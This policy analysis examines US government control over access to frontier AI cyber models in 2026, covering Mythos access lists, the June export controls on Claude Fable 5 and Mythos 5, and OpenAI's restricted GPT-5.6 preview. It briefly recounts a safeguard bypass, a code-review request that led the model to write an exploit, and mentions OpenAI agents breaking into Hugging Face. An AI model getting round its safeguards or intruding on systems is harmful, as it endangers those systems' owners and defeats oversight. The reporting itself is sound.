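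Japan asked Washington directly and did better. On 12 May its three largest banks sought access from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, at a meeting in Tokyo, and the Japanese government made the same request. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the American side signalled it would look favourably on giving the banks access. Three weeks later the government and several financial institutions were among the 150 new members, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Japan's banks and ministers evidently thought the US government had a say in who could use a private company's model, though Bessent's support may not have decided the matter, since Anthropic wanted to expand abroad anyway.

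Indian organisations asked Anthropic for access to Mythos in April. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs among the firms that wanted to check their own systems. India's national payments body also sought early access, according to Retail Banker International. Anthropic's June announcement did not list the new members or their countries, so it does not show whether any of these organisations succeeded.

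Others could expect information about the model but not necessarily access to it. Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies, including China. UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* attributes the request for the briefing to Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who chairs the board. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, argued that all institutions should have access to the model, both to prevent misuse and to keep competition fair.

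### Did the government only replace one unaccountable gatekeeper with another?

Anthropic was already choosing who got access with little accountability. In April it published no detailed criteria, named fewer than a quarter of the organisations it had chosen and offered no appeal to those it left out. It also had commercial ties to some of its partners. Amazon, Google and Broadcom had agreed to supply it with computing capacity, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold access to the model through their cloud services. These companies maintain software that billions of people use, so they may have belonged on any sensible list, but outsiders couldn't compare them with the organisations Anthropic turned down.

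*Glasswing exposed a governance gap* argues that no private company has the legitimacy to make such political choices, and that an outside body should hold developers to agreed rules. On this view, the White House at least represented the public. Misuse of the model could harm people with no dealings with Anthropic, and the government may know things about likely attackers that the company does not.

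Anthropic still chose which organisations could use the model, but they now needed the government's approval as well. An organisation that failed to get access could not tell which of the two had refused. The government also had its own interest in the decision, because the NSA was using the model and officials worried that new users would slow that work.

The government can also influence access to more models than a single company can. Anthropic could withhold only its own model, and OpenAI offered the Commission its competing cyber model while the EU waited for Mythos. If officials pressure every American developer, an excluded organisation may have no comparable alternative.

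RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded organisations have. Anthropic's April list fell short on criteria and recourse, but it was clear who had drawn it up, and the company later explained its reasoning and opened applications. An unnamed official confirmed the White House's objection, and the administration published neither criteria nor a way to contest it. There is a good case for public rules, but it does not justify letting the government veto access in private.

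In principle a government is more accountable than a company, because courts and legislators can review what it does. Such review works best when officials act formally. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked enforcement of President Trump's directive that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. The organisations that Anthropic wanted to add to its access list in April had no such directive to challenge.

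## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was legally binding, unlike the White House's private objection to Anthropic's access list in April. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department allowed some American organisations to regain access two weeks later and withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June.

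Fable 5 was already on sale when the order came, but the department relied on powers that also cover unreleased models. Those powers probably have a firmer legal basis when applied to models that have not been released.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for general use and had filters that blocked requests for cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defence. The US government, UK AISI and several private groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign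 military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no evidence for it. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running.

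On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The next day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined them. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

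Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under the original order, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could name its users.

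Lutnick's third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him as saying that a licence was "no longer required", even for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Some former users of Mythos 5 did not regain access, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign partners could have it, even though the legal requirement had ended.

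The controls also gave the government more access to Anthropic's future models. Before the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign its own staff to help them, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for government tests and research. On X, Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

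### What the Amazon researchers found

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which is ordinary work for a defender. Anthropic said at first that the model had found a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June, the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

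David Sacks described the danger as far greater, saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said it had seen no bypass that led to a harmful result.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government published no evidence against its findings. If Anthropic was right, attackers could still use other models to do everything described in the Amazon report after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

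Officials may still have acted reasonably on 12 June. Without its filters, the model underneath Fable 5 was better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Someone had just found a gap in those filters, and officials could not be sure how much further it went. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. The first test keeps controls rare but requires detailed knowledge of what every other model can do. The second is easier to apply and lets a government act before an ability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The Commerce Department never explained which test it used.

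Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is fair, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

Semafor reported that the government also worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a related report that a China-linked group had gained access, but that report rested on one source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. A list of approved users would have addressed such a concern in a way that a better classifier would not.

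### How the order worked in law

The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS requires licences for only some of the items covered, usually by putting a type of item on a public list with rules for each destination.

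BIS can impose a licence requirement without going through the control list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that the company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS keeps the letters confidential, and broader public rules often follow. No earlier letter had restricted who could use an AI model.

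Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the provision before. The other was the military intelligence regulation, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela and certain other countries.

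The military-intelligence rule was a poor fit for an order covering every foreign national. The text published by BIS defines a forbidden use narrowly, mostly as making, running or repairing military equipment in support of military-intelligence services. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The government could answer that a user in a friendly country can pass on access in seconds, but that argument would also justify banning foreign access to almost any online service with a military use.

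Another rule extended the order to people inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as refugees.

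### A security team with one foreign member

Suppose an American hospital company has a security team in Ohio made up of four US citizens and an engineer from India on a work visa. On 11 June, all five use Fable 5 to write and test the company's software.

After the letter, Anthropic needs a licence to serve the engineer but not the four citizens in Ohio. The department considers giving her access an export to India, even though she never leaves Ohio and the model runs on American servers. Anthropic would not need a licence for her if she were a permanent resident of the United States. It would need one for any of her American colleagues who logged in from Toronto, because the letter covered foreign destinations as well as foreign people.

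Anthropic cannot tell the five team members apart, so all of them lose access. The company could apply for a licence for the engineer, but officials start from a presumption of denial under the military-intelligence rule.

Even if Anthropic could have checked nationality, the hospital company would have had to change how the team worked. The engineer could not have used a colleague's account. It is less clear whether her colleagues could have shown her the model's answers, since the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual outputs. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to consider whether they needed internal checks on the nationality of people using AI.

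On 26 June, all five team members, including the engineer, can use Mythos 5 if the annex lists the hospital company. Otherwise the whole team keeps waiting, including the four citizens for whom Anthropic never needed a licence. On 1 July, all five regain access to Fable 5.

### Does answering a query release technology?

The engineer's case depends on whether Anthropic "releases" technology to her when the model answers her question. The letter assumed that it does. Nobody had settled the point before June, and the withdrawal left it open.

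The government's best argument is that a model's answers may be releases of technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a written exchange that passes technology to a foreign person is a release. The regulations define technology broadly, as information required to develop, produce or use an item. If a foreign user gets instructions from a model for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions may be technology, and the user has certainly received them. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers this reading arguable. Nobody can know in advance which questions will produce such answers, so the government could say it had to stop all foreign use until the filters worked.

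Officials could also point to distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A foreign laboratory that sends enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this, so it would struggle to dismiss the risk. In a short comment, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless calls the government's case persuasive and considers it prudent to stop the possible exports first and settle the technical facts afterwards.

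But someone who queries a model sees neither its weights nor its code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. The regulations include a warning to companies not to treat an advisory opinion as a ruling on what the regulations cover, so the opinions bind the department less firmly than a rule would. Still, the cloud industry had relied on them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

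Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the distillation argument by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. With enough effort, an engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If that risk doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make every query a release. BIS has also explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

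The critics have the better argument about ordinary use. Some answers may well contain controlled technology, but that cannot justify treating every answer as if it did. When one of Legion's Canadian employees asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, nothing in the reply would help anyone build a weapon. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items, but did not identify any dangerous output or any controlled item that the models help to make.

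The government has a stronger legal case for restricting access to the weights. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so a foreign employee who works with them directly receives something much closer to what the regulations were written to control. An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend in court, but it would not have affected ordinary customers.

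Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Legion also argued, according to Harvard Law Review, that the model and its outputs are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some controls. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a court may never rule on either argument. The department can therefore threaten another company with the same power, whose legality remains unsettled.

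### Why the power reaches unreleased models

This mechanism can apply to a model whether or not it is on sale. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers all items in the United States, with listed exceptions, including one for published software and information. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed that exception for Fable 5, which was widely available, although Anthropic had sold access to the model and kept the weights secret. The developer of an unreleased model could not claim the exception.

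A developer's researchers, who train a model and study its internals before its release, have the deepest access to it, and many of them are foreign. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. In the longer term, he expects it to make foreign researchers much harder to recruit.

The same reasoning has the awkward result that deeper access for outside testers is easier to forbid. A foreign evaluator who only sends questions through an API is in the same disputed position as a customer. One with white-box access can see the weights, so the government has a much stronger claim that technology has been transferred. University groups with foreign members would face the same problem.

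Officials have said they might use the power again. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was referring to developers who do not follow the voluntary testing process in the executive order of 2 June. A company deciding whether to volunteer an unreleased model for testing therefore has to consider that declining could lead to export controls.

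### No interagency review

At the same hearing, Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments help decide applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their approval to issue an "is informed" letter, which imposes the licence requirement. This is true even when the letter bars a model from every foreigner in the world.

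His explanation covers this type of letter better than it covers this letter's contents. Lutnick had also relied on the part of the 2018 act on emerging technologies, which requires a regular interagency process, including the Defense, Energy and State Departments, to identify such technologies. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the act's interagency and public-notice requirements, and if not, why it could skip them. They also asked who had done the technical tests and whether other companies' models had faced the same standard.

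Kessler gave only a partial answer about the evidence. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House, he said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk itself. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's conclusion that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, and with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's testers thought highly of the safeguards. The government could resolve this by publishing whatever assessment Lutnick had on 12 June.

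The need for speed is a fair reason to act without a full review, since a serious flaw in a public model could do damage within hours. It does not explain why the other departments could not have reviewed the order in the following days, while it was in force.

### Who lost access

All customers lost access to the two models, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The order itself applied only to users abroad and foreign nationals in the United States, including foreign employees of American companies and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The permission of 26 June covered only Mythos 5, so for four more days Anthropic's foreign engineers could work on Mythos 5 but were still formally barred from working on Fable 5, which runs on the same model.

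Cyber defenders in allied countries also lost access, and waited longer than American defenders to get it back. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the first list of approved organisations left them out. When the controls ended, foreign Glasswing partners still had no date for regaining access to Mythos 5. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that the order hurt defenders even though it was meant to stop attackers.

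The size of that harm is uncertain. Defenders still had older models. If Anthropic was right that those models could do everything in the Amazon report, few security teams can have suffered much from losing Fable 5, whose filters blocked most such work anyway. Mythos 5 was the greater loss, because no other model was as good at finding flaws. RUSI's lesson for allies, that they can lose access overnight, probably matters more to their planning than the 18 days did.

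A future order might affect fewer Americans. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can distinguish foreign users from Americans, it can comply with such an order without cutting off its American customers. American companies would then have less reason to protest, and foreign users could go without access for longer.

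### Anthropic's call for a statutory process

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes his proposal for mandatory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the rest of the proposal, which would let the government block a model if such tests showed unacceptable risks, but only with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

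Forecast International observes that the June order resembled what Amodei's essay described in some ways: it concerned one of his four risks, and the warning came from outside the government. The essay might therefore have weakened Anthropic's position in court if the company had sued. But the warning came from Amazon, which was hardly the kind of tester Amodei had in mind. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and no public standard defined what its researchers should test or what result should lead to a ban.

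In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, Anthropic would have known beforehand what level of risk could lead to a ban, and it would have received the evidence in writing and had a chance to answer. In June it at first received only a spoken description. The same threshold would also have applied to OpenAI and Google, which is especially important because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklist. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. His reaction does not prove that the order was a punishment, but without a published standard, Lutnick could not easily rule that out.

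Agreeing on a threshold would be difficult. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. It would score how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on what it adds to existing tools. It might score high on ease of use and ease of discovery, since it mostly involved asking the model to fix code. A regulator would still have to decide how to weigh the four scores, and should not leave that decision to the companies whose products are at stake.

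The Commerce Department could act sooner under its existing powers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control specifying which technical features of a model cause concern, so every developer could see whether its model was covered. That would address the secrecy and unequal treatment, but it would still rest on the disputed claim that using a model remotely is an export, which is why Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

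## The US executive order, the GPT-5.6 preview and the trusted-partner list

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. Under the order, officials also help choose "trusted partners", the outside organisations that may use those models early. On 26 June, before officials had worked out the details, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers at the government's request. The administration finished a detailed framework by 1 August and decided not to publish it.

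### The order's clauses on access

BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, writes that Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Under that draft, developers would have submitted models for review up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow their products, and that the signed order shortened the period to 30 days.

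Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the main clauses on access. It begins with a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These agencies must also set the threshold of ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in the scheme as a whole, but the order does not name it as a participant in this decision.

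The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. The NSA probably knows more than any other agency about how serious attackers work, but it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws and was already using Claude Mythos Preview. The threshold is also narrow, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its testers, would fall below it if its hacking skills were modest.

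A developer cannot look up the threshold. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, advises that companies whose models have significant cyber abilities should expect to need to ask the government whether they are covered. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, listed how this will be decided among the main questions the order left open.

Section 3 describes what a developer can do under the voluntary framework. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to its first outside partners on 1 October. During development, the company asks whether the model is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give officials access from 1 September, under rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, and those partners start using the model on 1 October. The public gets access later, but the order does not set a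 date.

The 30 days in the order's text are the days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reads the clause the same way. News reports often describe them as the last month before public release. The order puts no limit on how long the partners can have a model to themselves, so the public could wait far longer than 30 days after the government first gets access without anyone exceeding the period in the order.

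The executive order does not define a trusted partner. Its stated purposes for early access are to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The first could fit almost any business, while the second suggests banks, power companies and their software suppliers. Neither clearly includes university groups or non-profit evaluators that want to study a model's behaviour. The order also has no rule for settling disagreements between a developer and officials about a particular partner.

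Section 2 of the order, on protecting computer systems, requires CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and smaller operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm any that are found, and help distribute the patches.

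Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) highlights the disclaimer in its summary of the order. Because of the disclaimer, an official could not use section 3 to fine a company for releasing a model without review. But it limits only powers claimed under that section, and it left the Commerce Department's export powers untouched. Under a closing provision, the order gives nobody a right to enforce against the government, so an organisation left off a partner list could not rely on the order in court.

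### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict GPT-5.6, according to a 25 June Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. It paused the release when the White House asked, and consulted the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy about it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the preview on X with the words "Bad news".

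According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. At their request, it first gave access only to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The limit applied to all three models in the family: Sol, the largest; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it. The company said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the surest path to a broad release within weeks. It said it would work with the administration on the framework that the order required and on a process they could repeat for later models.

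The government's request evidently changed the launch, but OpenAI also gave its own reasons for caution in the same announcement. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. It therefore stayed below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work.

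It is less clear who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it simply sent officials a list. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". An Associated Press report carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also describes the customers as approved by the administration, and puts their number at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. Approval fits the evidence better than notification, since Altman had no obvious reason to overstate the government's role to his own employees.

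Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The article also says that a government-curated list of customers went beyond the voluntary review in the order. That is a fair reading, though the order does provide for choosing partners jointly. The larger problem was that the threshold and the framework were not due until August, so on 26 June OpenAI had no finished standard for determining whether GPT-5.6 was a covered model or what it had to do to end the preview.

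The preview lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that on 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Altman had reason to praise officials who would also see OpenAI's next model. But if the changes concerned the safeguards, the review altered the product as well as delaying it.

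The preview split the president's allies. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks warns that restricting access to the best American models departs from the strategy of winning a global race through innovation. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, objected that political appointees were choosing who got the newest model "company by company", without a law, a process or any oversight.

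### The July reports and the White House's denial

In July the administration negotiated with the companies over standards for future releases. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which credits the Financial Times.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the latest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. The report, which ChinaTechNews.com reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), contrasts this with Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, in which the developers had chosen the members. One source expected future rollouts to need explicit government approval for each partner.

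A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approved companies' releases. The official said that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is legally accurate, since no statute or regulation required OpenAI to ask permission, and OpenAI itself described the government's intervention as a request. But it leaves out that officials had just asked OpenAI to hold back a finished product, and that the Commerce Department had blocked Anthropic's models the month before. A company in OpenAI's position could decide freely only if it was confident that refusing would have no consequences.

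CNBC's sources also linked the approvals to Gold Eagle, a programme the administration had launched that week to work with private companies on finding and fixing software flaws. It appears to be the clearinghouse that section 2 of the order called for. One source said the programme would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models, but the order only gives the clearinghouse the job of coordinating scanning and patches. There may be a practical reason to give it both jobs, since officials who know which systems have unpatched flaws also know who most needs a model that can find them. The anonymous sources were describing a plan, however, and later events have only partly matched it. In October Anthropic let security teams apply to it directly for access to its cyber tools, so the company still made at least some access decisions itself.

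Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". Fortune (2026) reports that their letter cited both the export directive against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. Within two weeks, Anthropic had received a binding order and OpenAI only a request. The framework was an opportunity to replace both with a known procedure.

### What is known of the August framework

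The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had finished the framework by its deadline. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft in late July, and on 4 August officials went through the finished version with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, citing three sources, that only participating companies would receive the details.

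The public knows about the framework from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order's test was cyber ability alone, so the newer wording may be broader, or it may loosely describe the same classified threshold.

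The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly avoids restricting them once they are released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, a Politico article published through its sister outlet E&E News. The exemption makes some sense, because nobody can limit a model to trusted partners after strangers have copied it, and American officials have no practical way to make Chinese developers wait.

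The reasoning does not apply to an unreleased American open model. Its developer could show it to the government as easily as OpenAI showed GPT-5.6. The case for doing so is arguably stronger, because the developer cannot recall copies of an open model after release, while OpenAI can still add safeguards to its servers or withdraw its model.

During the 30 days of government review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and keep it in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. In the Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) points out that many earlier proposals for governing AI had overlooked companies' own use of unreleased models. The subject had become urgent because an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.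 Limiting staff access reduces that kind of danger and makes theft harder. A strict enough limit could also hinder the company's safety researchers during the month when officials are most likely to find problems for them to fix.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Tests of a nearly finished model produce results that apply to what the public will use, but any serious problem they reveal is found close to launch, when changes are expensive. Employees may also have been using earlier versions for months by then, so the limit on staff access comes late in the period when internal use carries a risk.

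Several administration officials, rather than one office or agency, would conduct the review. This could bring in more kinds of expertise and make it harder for a single official to favour or punish a company. But it also makes responsibility harder to trace. A developer that gets conflicting advice may not know whose view counts, and Congress has no single agency head to question about the outcome. Trahan wants a civilian agency to do this work in the open, instead of officials "buried inside the national security apparatus".

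### Who counts as a trusted partner

The accounts of the framework contain no public criteria for partners and leave unclear whether foreign governments can qualify. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply. Both had good reason to want an answer, because the June export controls had just cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models.

American companies were also confused. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports confusion about the programme outside the administration and describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that wants to protect itself does not know whether to apply to OpenAI, the ONCD or some other office, what security it must have in place, or whether acceptance for one model covers the next. If it hears nothing, it cannot tell who turned it down,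 as was the case with Glasswing in April.

Besides a head start on repairs, membership can give a company a commercial advantage. Anthropic had confined its Glasswing partners to cybersecurity work, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to its preview customers through its API and its coding tool, Codex, and wanted to see whether they could get on with their normal work. A software company among the 20 could presumably use the model to write its own products for almost two weeks while its competitors waited. The advantage is modest for a single release, but the same firms might get it each time if the list carries over to later models.

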